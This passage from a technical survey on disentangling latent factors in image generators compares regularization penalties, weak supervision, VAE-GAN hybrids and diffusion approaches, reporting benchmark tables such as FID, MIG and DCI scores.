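where $J_i$ is the column for latent variable $i$. The penalty is zero when the columns are orthogonal, the property that can make factors identifiable under the conditions described earlier. Unlike path length regularization, it does not require the columns to have equal lengths. Wei and colleagues estimate it with the same random vectors.

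The Hessian Penalty can be large for a disentangled generator even when the orthogonality penalty is close to zero. Take a blurred spot of light whose brightness at pixel $(u, v)$ is $f(u - x)\,g(v - y)$, where one latent variable sets $x$ and another sets $y$. The mixed derivative is $f'g'$, which is nonzero at most pixels near the spot, so the Hessian Penalty would be positive if applied to the pixels. The dot product of the two Jacobian columns is the product of $\sum f f'$ and $\sum g g'$. These sums are approximately half the total change in $f^2$ and $g^2$ across the image. Both functions are zero at the edges, so the sums are about zero, and so is the orthogonality penalty. Wei and colleagues argued that the Hessian Penalty handles factors such as shape, size and rotation poorly because it treats each output separately. In practice, both methods apply their penalties to the generator's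 intermediate layers, where such interactions may be weaker.

As in VAEs, orthogonality alone does not determine how to separate factors of equal strength, such as the horizontal and vertical position of a round spot. However, the traversals that Wei and colleagues published for dSprites show separate variables for horizontal and vertical position. The square range of positions in dSprites may have led to this separation, as in the theorem by Simon and colleagues.

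Path length regularization can work against the orthogonality penalty, because if the regularization succeeded completely, every rotation of the code would satisfy both penalties.

Both groups tested their methods on Progressive GAN with 12 latent variables and 128×128-pixel images. Edges+Shoes mixes 50,000 photographs of shoes with 50,000 outline drawings. CLEVR-Simple has about 10,000 rendered scenes of one object, which vary in four factors. CLEVR-Complex has about the same number of scenes, each with two objects and ten factors in total. The table shows the VP score, which was introduced with VPGAN and measures how well a network can identify which latent variable changed.

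| Method | Edges+Shoes VP | Edges+Shoes FID | CLEVR-Simple VP | CLEVR-Simple FID | CLEVR-Complex VP | CLEVR-Complex FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 15.5 | 10.8 | 27.2 | 3.8 | 25.5 | 5.5 |
| InfoGAN | 15.6 | 10.4 | 28.7 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 4.2 |
| SeFa | 24.1 | 10.8 | 58.4 | 3.8 | 30.9 | 5.5 |
| Hessian Penalty | 28.6 | 17.3 | 71.3 | 6.1 | 42.9 | 7.1 |
| Orthogonal Jacobian | 32.3 | 16.1 | 76.9 | 4.9 | 48.8 | 10.7 |

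Both penalties raised the VP score but worsened FID on all three datasets. On CLEVR-Simple, SeFa gained 31 of the 50 VP points that the orthogonality penalty gained, without reducing realism, because it leaves the generator unchanged. On CLEVR-Complex, it gained only 5 of 23 points, so retraining mattered more there. Each score comes from a single model, with no measure of variation between runs.

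How much the penalty worsens FID also depends on how it is added during training. The figures for the Hessian Penalty come from fine-tuning a trained GAN while gradually increasing the penalty's weight. When Peebles and colleagues trained with the penalty from the start, FID on CLEVR-Simple was 25.0 instead of 6.1. On another version of that dataset, they gave the generator only three latent variables for the four factors, and FID rose from 3.4 to 26.8 with the Hessian Penalty but only to 4.6 with the orthogonality penalty. On a dataset with a single factor, both penalties improved FID.

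One reason for the damage is that a generator can satisfy either penalty by not using its inputs. If a latent variable has no effect, it cannot interact or overlap with any other. This is useful when the code has too many variables. On CLEVR-Simple, the Hessian Penalty left six of the twelve variables with almost no effect. But the same incentive can remove real variation from the images, and Peebles and colleagues reported that the generator sometimes collapsed when they introduced the penalty too suddenly. The penalty also did not fully separate the factors on CLEVR-Complex, where one variable changed the colours of both objects.

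### Masks and simple changes

In *Where and What?* (2021), Zhu, Xu and Tao started from the idea that people can name a change more easily if it affects one part of the image and looks simple. The researchers, who had also developed VPGAN, extended an InfoGAN with a separate mechanism for each of these two properties.

For the first, each latent variable can modify the generator's feature maps only inside a soft mask:

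$$\Gamma_{\text{new}} = (1 - \Pi) \odot \Gamma + \Pi \odot \hat{\Gamma}$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the stack of feature maps, $\hat{\Gamma}$ is the stack as modified by the latent variable, and $\Pi$ is the mask, with values between 0 and 1. The mask is an average of a few rectangles whose position and size the network learns. For example, a variable that controls a fringe of hair can have a mask over the top of the face.

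For the second, the program changes one latent variable and generates one image before the change and one after. A network then estimates both codes. Both estimates of the changed variable have to be correct, but for each of the other variables only the average of the two estimates does. If an unchanged variable has the value 0.5 and the estimates are 0.3 and 0.7, the loss for that variable is zero. The loss therefore rewards the generator most for making the changed variable easy to read.

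To measure the result, Zhu and colleagues introduced traversal perceptual length (TPL), which adds up the visible change along each latent axis. Unlike perceptual path length, TPL changes when the code rotates. In an example with wall colour and floor colour, TPL was lowest when each axis controlled one colour. Across VAEs trained on dSprites, lower TPL correlated with a higher DCI disentanglement score. The rank correlation was 0.72 among models that used more than four latent variables, but only 0.44 among all models, because a model that leaves out factors also has a low TPL.

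| Model | CelebA TPL | CelebA FID | FFHQ TPL | FFHQ FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | 10.9 | 6.0 | 33.4 | 11.0 |
| With the loss for simple changes | 8.5 | 6.2 | 30.7 | 13.8 |
| With masks | 9.9 | 5.9 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| With both | 8.1 | 6.0 | 18.7 | 13.5 |

On CelebA at 128×128 pixels, the two changes together lowered TPL by a quarter and left FID unchanged. On FFHQ at 512×512, they lowered TPL by 44% and raised FID by 2.5. Some of the drop in TPL on FFHQ may reflect lost variation, which would also raise FID.

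On FFHQ, a moderate loss weight gave better realism and disentanglement than a very small one, so the weight did not simply trade one for the other. With both mechanisms in place, FID was 23.7 at a weight of 0.001, 13.5 at 0.01 and 16.0 at 0.1, and TPL was also best at 0.01.

The loss helped on datasets with known factors. On dSprites, it raised the mean FactorVAE score over ten seeds from InfoGAN's 0.65 to 0.84. On Shapes3D, the score was 0.92 with both the loss and the masks, against 0.84 for InfoGAN. Zhu and colleagues left the masks out on dSprites, where an object can appear anywhere in the image. With masks the score there was 0.81, but the difference from 0.84 is smaller than its standard error.

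### Ten directions per layer

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Householder Projector for Unsupervised Latent Semantics Discovery*, applied an exact constraint to the matrices that SeFa analyses, which turn a latent code into settings for StyleGAN's layers. In an ordinary StyleGAN, a few directions account for most of such a matrix's effect, and Song and colleagues argued that these directions therefore mix several factors. They replaced each matrix with

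$$A = U S V^\top, \qquad S = \mathrm{diag}(1, \ldots, 1, 0, \ldots, 0)$$

where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal matrices and $S$ contains ten ones. A layer then responds equally strongly to ten perpendicular directions in the latent space and not at all to the others. To keep $U$ and $V$ orthogonal during training, the method builds them from Householder reflections, matrices of the form $I - 2hh^\top/\lVert h \rVert^2$, and learns the vectors $h$.

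They inserted these matrices into pretrained StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 networks, then fine-tuned the networks for about 1% of the original training time. They also fine-tuned the same networks with the Hessian Penalty and the orthogonality penalty. The table gives the FID scores.

| Generator and dataset | Original | Hessian Penalty | Orthogonal Jacobian | Householder Projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
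| StyleGAN2, faces (FFHQ) | 4.48 | 4.66 | 4.51 | 4.40 |
| StyleGAN2, churches | 4.61 | 3.78 | 3.77 | 3.72 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 8.37 | 8.31 | 8.39 | 8.46 |
| StyleGAN3, faces in art | 15.33 | 17.32 | 17.55 | 16.89 |
| StyleGAN3, animal faces | 4.40 | 5.33 | 5.45 | 4.98 |
| StyleGAN3, full-body photographs | 2.54 | 5.38 | 4.78 | 4.17 |

On StyleGAN2, FID barely changed for faces and cats. It improved for churches by about the same amount with all three methods, so the extra training probably caused the gain. On StyleGAN3, all three made FID worse on every dataset. Song and colleagues suspected their batch size, which was half the original. But the comparison doesn't include a StyleGAN3 fine-tuned at that batch size without a penalty, so the cause could be the batch size or the penalties.

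To measure side effects on faces, they edited pose, age, gender, glasses and smile, and computed how strongly each edit correlated with each attribute. On average, 72% of the total correlation fell on the intended attribute with the Householder Projector, compared with 39% for SeFa, 42% for the orthogonality penalty and 37% for the Hessian Penalty. The gain was largest for glasses, where the share rose from 23% with SeFa to 88% with the Householder Projector. FID on the same dataset was slightly better than for the original network, so this is the clearest case in these experiments of cleaner control without a loss of realism. But path length was nearly the same for all three fine-tuned networks (966 to 993).

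The constraint cannot fully explain the clean edits. All ten directions have equal strength, so rotating them among themselves, together with the matching columns of $U$, leaves $A$, the images and the adversarial loss unchanged. The choice of directions must therefore depend on the start of fine-tuning, where Song and colleagues take $U$ and $V$ from the original network, and on the path that training follows. The method may work mainly by preserving and sharpening directions that the original GAN already had.

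### A few labels

Labels can settle the choice of axes directly. In Semi-StyleGAN, Nie and colleagues gave the true factor codes for a small random share of the training images. Apart from the adversarial loss, the generator and the encoder minimise

$$\text{generator:}\quad \gamma_G\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$$

$$\text{encoder:}\quad \gamma_E\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{code}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$$

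$\mathcal{L}_{\text{code}}$ is the encoder's error on generated images, as in Info-StyleGAN, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}$ is its error on labelled real images. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}}$ is its error on blends of a labelled image and a generated one, where the target is the same blend of their codes. For example, if a blend is 80% a labelled image with brightness 0 and 20% a generated image with brightness 1, the target brightness is 0.2.

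The label term affects the generator only indirectly. The encoder learns from the labels what each entry of the code means, and the generator learns to make images from which the encoder can recover the correct code. By default, $\gamma_E$ is zero, so the encoder does not adapt to the generator if it uses the code in an unwanted way.

To score the generator separately, Nie and colleagues defined MIG-gen. They first train an "oracle" encoder on all the labels. They then generate images from known codes and let the oracle read the factors from each image. Writing $c_k$ for entry $k$ of the code and $\hat{c}_j$ for the oracle's reading of factor $j$, the score is

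$$\text{MIG-gen} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{I(\hat{c}_{\text{first}}; c_k) - I(\hat{c}_{\text{second}}; c_k)}{H(\hat{c}_k)}$$

where "first" and "second" are the two factors that share the most information with $c_k$. Ordinary MIG starts from a factor and compares latent variables, while MIG-gen starts from an input and compares the factors it affects. If the entry for colour controlled shape and the entry for shape controlled colour, MIG-gen could still be perfect. A second score, L2-gen, catches this mistake because it measures the distance between the code and the oracle's reading.

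On Isaac3D at 512×512 pixels, labelling 0.25% of the images, or about 1,840, gave nearly the same scores as labelling all of them. On Falcor3D, a set of renderings of a living room with seven factors of lighting and camera position, a similar result required labels for 2.5% of the images, or about 5,830. Nie and colleagues assessed these models with disentanglement scores and traversals, not FID, so the evidence about realism is visual. On CelebA at 256×256 pixels, Semi-StyleGAN used labels for 0.5% of the photographs to control 40 attributes. Some edits also changed the background slightly, which Nie and colleagues attributed to unlabelled factors.

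A generator trained this way only covers combinations like those in its training set. It could not place the robot arm on the right of the kitchen, because the arm was always in the middle in the training images. Nie and colleagues therefore built a second version that receives a small copy of a real image and adds only the fine detail. This version could change the lighting and colours in a picture of the arm on the right holding an unfamiliar object, but it could no longer control the arm's position.

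### When the encoder and the generator differ

Nie and colleagues reported what they called a crucial trade-off between the encoder's ability to read factors from images and the generator's ability to control them. They varied the losses while using labels for 0.1% of the images in Isaac3D and 0.5% of those in Falcor3D. In the table, MIG measures disentanglement in the encoder, and MIG-gen measures it in the generator.

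| Training | Isaac3D MIG | Isaac3D MIG-gen | Falcor3D MIG | Falcor3D MIG-gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.812 ± 0.020 | 0.965 ± 0.014 | 0.704 ± 0.007 | 0.754 ± 0.017 |
| Without blended images | 0.765 ± 0.042 | 0.945 ± 0.011 | 0.674 ± 0.011 | 0.632 ± 0.058 |
| $\gamma_E$ = 10 | 0.880 ± 0.120 | 0.888 ± 0.087 | 0.643 ± 0.035 | 0.636 ± 0.065 |
| No code term for the generator | 0.719 ± 0.014 | 0.130 ± 0.054 | 0.680 ± 0.016 | 0.034 ± 0.028 |

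The last row shows that a model can have a good encoder even when its generator offers almost no separate control over the factors. Without the code term, little in training pushes the generator to use the factor code, while the encoder still learns from the labels. A model can therefore have one ability without the other, but this result does not show that one comes at the expense of the other.

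The evidence for a trade-off comes from the row with $\gamma_E$ = 10. On Isaac3D, MIG rose by 0.068 and MIG-gen fell by 0.077, but with four runs per setting, these changes are only about 1.1 and 1.7 standard errors. On Falcor3D, both scores fell. The best setting may differ between the two abilities, but these runs do not establish a general conflict.

Training with the generator also did little to improve the encoder. An encoder trained alone, with blended images, reached a MIG of 0.834 on Isaac3D and 0.701 on Falcor3D, about the same as Semi-StyleGAN. Adversarial training mainly added controlled image generation.

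### Paired images

Pairs of images can replace labels. It may be hard to assign a number to a style of glasses, but easy to collect photographs of different people wearing the same glasses. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained GANs on such pairs and proved what the pairs guarantee about disentanglement. The generator makes two images that share one latent variable and differ at random in the others, and the discriminator compares these generated pairs with real pairs that share one factor.

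Shu and colleagues split disentanglement into two properties. For a latent variable meant to control size, they are:

- **Consistency:** while the variable stays fixed, size stays fixed, whatever the other variables do.
- **Restrictiveness:** when only this variable changes, nothing except size changes.

Real pairs that share size guarantee consistency, meaning that fixing the shared latent variable also fixes size. Both objects in every real pair have the same size, so if the generated pairs have exactly the same distribution, the two objects in each generated pair must also have the same size.

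These pairs do not guarantee restrictiveness. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are uniform between 0 and 1, size equals $z_1$, and hue, a position on the colour wheel, equals $z_1 + z_2$, with values above 1 wrapping around to 0. Two images that share $z_1$ have the same size and independent hues, just like the real pairs. The discriminator therefore cannot distinguish the generated pairs from the real ones, even though changing $z_1$ alters both size and hue.

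A second set of pairs, which share hue, reveals the problem, because two generated images that share $z_2$ but differ in $z_1$ have different hues, while the real pairs have matching hues. Shu and colleagues proved more generally that if every latent variable is consistent with its own factor, every variable is also restricted to that factor, and the model is fully disentangled. They also proved that combining pairs that share size and shape with pairs that share shape and colour guarantees consistency for shape. Their experiments tested the guarantees and the failures that the theory predicts.

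The definitions allow correlated factors, as long as the latent variables can be correlated in the same way. For pairs of images, entanglement affects the adversarial loss. The generator that mixes size and hue makes perfectly realistic single images, but the discriminator can distinguish its pairs with a shared $z_2$ from real pairs. Matching the real distribution of pairs more closely therefore requires separating the factors better. The proof assumes that this match is exact and that every factor can be read from the image, so it does not cover a factor that is sometimes hidden, such as the colour of an object behind another.

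## Experiments with hybrids of VAEs and realistic image generators

A GAN's loss cannot determine its latent axes, but labels and paired images can. A trained VAE can also determine them, without human labelling, because the separate noise levels in its encoder favour particular axes. Several groups have therefore used a VAE to find a short disentangled code and a stronger generator to turn that code into a realistic image.

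### ID-GAN

Lee and colleagues trained ID-GAN in two steps. They first trained a VAE, such as a β-VAE, and kept its encoder $q(c|x)$, which reads a short code $c$ from an image. They then froze the encoder and trained a GAN whose generator receives the code together with free noise $s$. To draw a code, the program picks a real image and encodes it. The objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}}(D, G) - \lambda\, \mathcal{R}_{\text{ID}}(G), \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\text{ID}}(G) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(c\,|\,G(s,c))\big] + H(c)$$

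The second term rewards images from which the frozen encoder can recover the code that went in. The entropy $H(c)$ is a constant.

The formula resembles InfoGAN's, except that ID-GAN's encoder is frozen. InfoGAN trains its network $Q$ together with the generator, so the two can converge on any mixture of factors. If ID-GAN's encoder encodes colour and size separately, the rotated generator from the earlier example would turn the code (1, 0) into an image that the encoder maps to (0.71, 0.71), and the reward would fall. The generator therefore has to use the VAE's axes.

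Lee and colleagues saw two more advantages in a VAE's encoder. A VAE can leave some latent variables unused when there are more variables than factors, while InfoGAN's reward pushes every variable to carry information. InfoGAN's $Q$ also learns only from generated images, so it misses any factor that the generator leaves out.

The first tests used three variants of dSprites: one with coloured shapes, one with crops of the painting *The Scream* as background, and one with random noise instead. Every model had ten latent variables, and the GANs received no extra noise. The table gives means over five seeds. Lee and colleagues replaced Inception with a network trained on dSprites factors to compute these FIDs, so the values are not comparable with FIDs on photographs.

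| Model | Colour: FactorVAE score | Colour: FID | Scream: FactorVAE score | Scream: FID | Noise: FactorVAE score | Noise: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.67 | 15.13 | 0.57 | 7.33 | 0.32 | 3.46 |
| FactorVAE | 0.69 | 10.71 | 0.57 | 6.35 | 0.40 | 2.48 |
| GAN | – | 0.30 | – | 0.11 | – | 9.74 |
| InfoGAN | 0.34 | 30.55 | 0.29 | 5.77 | 0.22 | 5.51 |
| OOGAN | 0.32 | 5.67 | 0.21 | 3.70 | 0.21 | 9.52 |
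| InfoGAN-CR | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 6.05 | 0.27 | 48.52 |
| ID-GAN with β-VAE | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 12.42 |
| ID-GAN with FactorVAE | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 2.07 |

On the first two datasets, ID-GAN with β-VAE made images about as realistic as a plain GAN's, using the same codes from which β-VAE alone made blurred images. On the noisy backgrounds, this combination had a worse FID than β-VAE alone.

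Lee and colleagues computed ID-GAN's disentanglement scores with the VAE's frozen encoder, so the scores equal the VAE's and measure how well the encoder recovers the factors, not how well the generator controls them. The GAN baselines may also have been weak. Jeon and colleagues got a FactorVAE score of 0.55 from InfoGAN on coloured dSprites, while Lee and colleagues got 0.34.

For photographs and chairs, ID-GAN had 20 disentangled variables and 256 noise variables. At 64×64 pixels, its FID was close to a plain GAN's.

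| Model | 3D Chairs | Cars | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 108.0 | 235.3 | 166.0 |
| GAN | 24.2 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| InfoGAN | 60.5 | 13.7 | 4.9 |
| ID-GAN with β-VAE | 25.4 | 15.0 | 4.1 |

The two steps can also work at different resolutions. Lee and colleagues trained the β-VAE on 64×64 faces and the generator on faces of up to 1024×1024 pixels, and shrank each generated image before passing it to the encoder. At full size, changing one code variable altered the viewing angle or hairstyle but preserved the person's identity. They described these as the first photorealistic images at that resolution made from a disentangled representation. The evidence is visual, since they reported neither FID nor a disentanglement score at this size.

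### Training both parts together

An older kind of hybrid trains all its parts at once. In VAE-GAN, which Larsen and colleagues proposed in 2016, a VAE's decoder is also the generator of a GAN, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Lee and colleagues used dSprites to test a version based on β-VAE. They also tested an "end-to-end" ID-GAN, which has a separate generator but trains it together with the encoder.

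| Model | FactorVAE score | MIG | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 37.8 ± 24.6 |
| VAE-GAN | 0.46 ± 0.18 | 0.13 ± 0.11 | 33.5 ± 24.9 |
| ID-GAN, end-to-end | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.13 ± 0.09 | 3.2 ± 2.4 |
| ID-GAN, two steps | 0.65 ± 0.08 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 2.0 ± 1.7 |

Lee and colleagues attributed the problem to how the adversarial loss affects the encoder. A discriminator can often tell real images from generated ones by their fine detail. If its training signal reaches the encoder, the encoder learns to store that detail in the code, which leaves less room for the main factors. Freezing the encoder prevents this by blocking the signal.

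They did not test this explanation separately, and dSprites has no texture, so the only fine detail there is the outline of each shape. With five seeds per method, the drops in disentanglement are also only about two to two and a half standard errors. Still, realism itself is unlikely to have caused these drops, because VAE-GAN lost about as much disentanglement as the end-to-end ID-GAN but gained hardly any realism. The two-step ID-GAN had the best FID and kept the β-VAE's disentanglement scores.

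### DAVA: a discriminator without real images

Adversarial training can also help a VAE's encoder if the discriminator compares two kinds of decoder output instead of real and generated images. In *DAVA*, Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023) trained a VAE with a discriminator that must distinguish the VAE's ordinary reconstructions from images that the decoder makes from shuffled codes, in which each latent variable takes its value from a different image in the batch.

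Suppose two latent variables record an object's position along the two diagonals of the frame. The codes of real images always place the object inside the frame, but a shuffled code can combine the extremes of both diagonals, which places it outside. The decoder was not trained on such codes, so the discriminator can learn to recognise the images it produces from them. If the variables record horizontal and vertical position instead, every combination gives a normal image, and the discriminator can do no better than chance. FactorVAE's discriminator compares the shuffled and unshuffled codes directly.

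Training maximises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} - \gamma\,\Big(D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - C\Big)^4 - \mu\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}}$ rewards accurate reconstruction, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ is high when the discriminator succeeds, and $C$ is the amount of information the code may hold. While the discriminator is close to guessing, $C$ rises and the VAE can learn another factor. When its accuracy improves, $C$ stops rising and $\mu$ grows until the code is disentangled again.

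The method therefore needs no separate tuning for each dataset. On Shapes3D, DAVA reached a DCI disentanglement of 0.78. The best competing VAE method also reached 0.78 with its best setting, but averaged 0.70 over all settings tried.

DAVA does not make a VAE's images as sharp as a GAN's. On CelebA, its FID was only about as good as that of the best VAEs in the comparison. Estermann and Wattenhofer also had to make the adversarial signal 300 times weaker for the decoder than for the encoder, because a stronger one harmed reconstruction.

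The method assumes that the factors are independent. In the earlier example of cows and camels, shuffling would produce too many cows on sand, so the loss would penalise even a perfectly disentangled code.

### The Denoising Multi-β VAE

Uppal, Takida and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Multi-β VAE*, kept the two steps but replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise in small steps. The first step trains a single VAE at many values of β. The encoder and decoder both receive β as an input, and training maximises

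$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z_\beta)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_\beta|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

averaged over β between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the model is a plain autoencoder, at 0.5 it is an ordinary VAE, and at 1 the code contains no information about the image. Because the ratio of the two weights sets the balance, a β of 0.9 here corresponds to 9 on the usual scale.

The noise in the code grows with β, much as it grows with each step of the noising process used to train a diffusion model. The second network reverses this, moving in small steps from a code at high β, which decodes to a blurred image, towards β = 0, where the decoder produces a sharp one. Unlike in ordinary diffusion, where only the noise level changes between steps, the encoder's mean changes too, so the network predicts both the noise and the change in the mean. Starting from pure noise gives a new image.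 To edit an existing image, the program encodes it at a chosen β, shifts the code, then denoises and decodes the shifted code.

Uppal and colleagues measured both image realism and disentanglement on CelebA. The table gives FID and the total AUROC difference (TAD), which is higher when single latent variables uniquely capture labelled attributes. InfoDiffusion and DisDiff are earlier diffusion methods for disentanglement.

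| Model | TAD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.088 ± 0.043 | 99.8 ± 2.4 |
| InfoDiffusion | 0.299 ± 0.006 | 23.6 ± 1.3 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 ± 0.010 | 18.3 ± 2.1 |
| Denoising Multi-β VAE | 0.378 ± 0.017 | 17.9 ± 1.9 |

The lead over DisDiff is clear in TAD but not in FID. The CelebA VAE also still uses adversarial training, because its loss includes a GAN term.

On the standard benchmarks with known factors, the model did about as well as dedicated methods.

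| Model | Cars3D MIG | Cars3D DCI | Shapes3D MIG | Shapes3D DCI | MPI3D MIG | MPI3D DCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.128 | 0.160 | 0.411 | 0.611 | 0.098 | 0.246 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.406 | 0.613 | 0.108 | 0.239 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.297 | 0.478 | 0.161 | 0.242 |
| Denoising Multi-β VAE | 0.117 | 0.157 | 0.422 | 0.621 | 0.147 | 0.253 |

All of these scores are lower than those Ren and colleagues reported in 2021 for DisCo on a StyleGAN2. Uppal and colleagues also chose β separately for each dataset by scoring 500 values, which requires knowing the true factors. The best values were 0.57 for Cars3D, 0.42 for Shapes3D and 0.56 for MPI3D, or about 1.3, 0.7 and 1.3 on the usual scale. The most disentangled codes therefore came from settings close to an ordinary VAE rather than heavily penalised ones, although the decoder's learned noise level also affects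 the balance between reconstruction and the penalty.

It is unclear why this VAE's axes should match the factors. Its encoder adds equally strong noise in every direction, unlike an ordinary VAE's, so rotating the code changes neither term of the loss. Any tendency for the axes to match the factors must have another source, perhaps the encoder's convolutional layers.

For larger images, Uppal and colleagues trained separate models with codes of 4,096 numbers. The table compares these models' FID at 256×256 pixels with that of two GANs and UDM, a 2021 diffusion model.

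| Model | CelebA-HQ | FFHQ | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN | 8.0 | – | – |
| StyleGAN | – | 4.16 | 2.35 |
| UDM | 7.16 | 5.54 | 4.57 |
| Denoising Multi-β VAE | 6.41 | 5.45 | 3.2 |

The images are good, but Uppal and colleagues did not compute disentanglement scores for the large models. They edited faces by using PCA after training to find directions in the latent code, as GANSpace does, instead of changing single latent variables.

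### Factors left to the noise

A sceptic could object that dividing the work into two steps only hides the trade-off, because the first step discards whatever it cannot disentangle and the second brings it back in a form that nobody controls. ID-GAN's faces partly support this objection. The code variables set the viewing angle, skin colour and overall shape of the hair, while the noise variables set identity, expression, fine hairstyle and background. The disentanglement scores cover only the code variables. ID-GAN has no separate variables for a smile or a hairstyle, which people would want to control.

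On Cars3D, the multi-β VAE's code held more information about camera height as β rose, but less about the car's identity. Denoising a code from high β therefore gives a sharp image of a car at the right angle, but it may be a different car.

*Improving the Reconstruction of Disentangled Representation Learners via Multi-Stage Modelling* (Srivastava, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) directly tested whether the extra variables override the code. In its model, MS-VAE, a β-TCVAE first produces a blurred image. A second VAE then sharpens the image using extra variables, which can only scale and shift the network's feature maps. On SmallNORB, a set of images of objects under different lighting and camera angles, MS-VAE's reconstructions had an FID of 59, compared with 146 for a β-TCVAE with as many parameters.

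Srivastava and colleagues then passed the finished images through the first encoder again. When they kept the blurred image and drew the extra variables at random, the result still contained most of the information in the original code. When they kept the extra variables and replaced the blurred image with noise, very little of that information remained. The code therefore still controlled the factors it had captured.

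The factors missing from the code moved to the extra variables. When the code had only two variables for Cars3D, the extra variables captured properties such as colour. On SmallNORB, increasing the regularization by raising β made an object's properties harder to predict from the code and easier to predict from the extra variables, so the controllable part of the model captured less.

Making a generator's images match the code may also reduce realism slightly. When Lee and colleagues removed the reward $\mathcal{R}_{\text{ID}}$ from ID-GAN on CelebA at 128×128 pixels, FID improved from 6.6 to 5.8, but the images often no longer matched their codes. This difference in FID is tiny compared with the gap between a GAN and a VAE. On dSprites, FID stayed good for values of λ from 0.001 to 1, and increasing λ improved it over part of that range.

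The objection is right that the first step limits the result. If the VAE's encoder mixes two factors, the reward makes the generator mix them too. On coloured dSprites, ID-GAN had a MIG of 0.32 with a β-VAE's code, but only 0.16 with an ordinary VAE's. Jin, Li and colleagues (2024) made the same criticism of one-way transfer from a β-VAE in *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback*. Their method also passes information back from a diffusion model to the VAE. As the diffusion model turns noise into an image, the falling entropy of the unfinished image determines how much information the VAE's code may hold.

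The generator can control the factors less cleanly than the encoder reads them. Suppose the code $c$ is +1 for a face turned right and −1 for a face turned left, and the encoder does not record smiles. A noise variable $s$ is also +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the generator draws a smile whenever $c \cdot s = 1$. Half of the faces in each direction then smile, so the images can have exactly the right distribution, and the encoder can still read the direction perfectly. Yet with the noise fixed, turning the head always switches the smile on or off. ID-GAN's loss does not penalise this. A latent traversal would reveal it, because it holds the noise fixed. The traversals that Lee and colleagues published show no such side effect on identity.

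## Comparisons with diffusion and flow models

Diffusion and flow models learn to make realistic images without a discriminator. Since 2023 they have outperformed the older GANs and VAEs on most disentanglement benchmarks, and on photographs of faces their images have become more realistic at the same time. Realism is therefore unlikely to be what kept GANs from separating factors. It is harder to tell whether adversarial training was the obstacle, because the newer systems differ from the old GANs in much more than the loss.

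### From noise to an image

To train a diffusion model, the program mixes an image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from about 1 to about 0 as the step $t$ increases. At $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0.5 times the image plus 0.87 times the noise. A network estimates the noise from the mixture, and the loss is the squared error of this estimate. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each of many steps.

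Flow matching connects a noise sample to an image by a straight line, $x_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\,x$, and trains a network to estimate the velocity $x - \epsilon$ from a point on the line. If a pixel is −1 in the noise and 0.5 in the image, the target is 1.5 at every $t$. Lines between many pairs of noise and image pass near any point, so the network learns their average velocity there. Following this velocity from a fresh sample of noise produces a new image.

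Diffusion and flow models have no short latent code of their own. They start from noise that has as many numbers as the image, and *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space* (2024) points out that a diffusion model has a different latent space at every step. It cites a comparison by Schaerf and colleagues, which found that StyleGAN's latent space arranged colours much as human perception does, but the latent spaces of diffusion models did not.

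Methods for disentanglement therefore add an encoder, which reads the clean image and passes a code to the denoising network. The denoising network can use the code to scale and shift its feature maps, as StyleGAN does, or it can use cross-attention. With cross-attention, the code is a set of vectors called tokens. Each location in a feature map receives an average of information from the tokens, weighted by how well each token matches the features at that location. When noise hides whether a wall is red or blue, a code that records wall colour lowers the denoising error, so training the two networks together teaches the encoder to put information about the image into the code.

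### Denoising without a reward for separate factors

Like the adversarial loss, this loss need not change when the code is rotated, because a denoiser that first multiplies the code by a learned matrix can undo the rotation. Li, Ma and colleagues observe in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement* (2026) that diffusion and flow models trained mainly to generate images often entangle factors. Diff-AE, a diffusion autoencoder that Preechakul and colleagues introduced in 2022, is an early example of this entanglement without a discriminator. On CelebA its FID of 22.7 was far better than β-VAE's, but its TAD score for separating labelled attributes was only 0.155.

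Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DisDiff*, added an explicit reward for separating factors. They froze a trained diffusion model and trained an encoder that turns an image into several vectors, one for each factor they hoped to separate. A decoder turns each vector into a correction to the denoising step, and together the corrections steer the frozen model towards the original image. To separate the factors, they apply only one correction, such as the third vector's, and encode the resulting image. The loss is low if the third vector now matches the original image's and the other vectors have not changed. Like the guessing games of InfoGAN-CR and VPGAN, this rewards changes with separate, recognisable effects.

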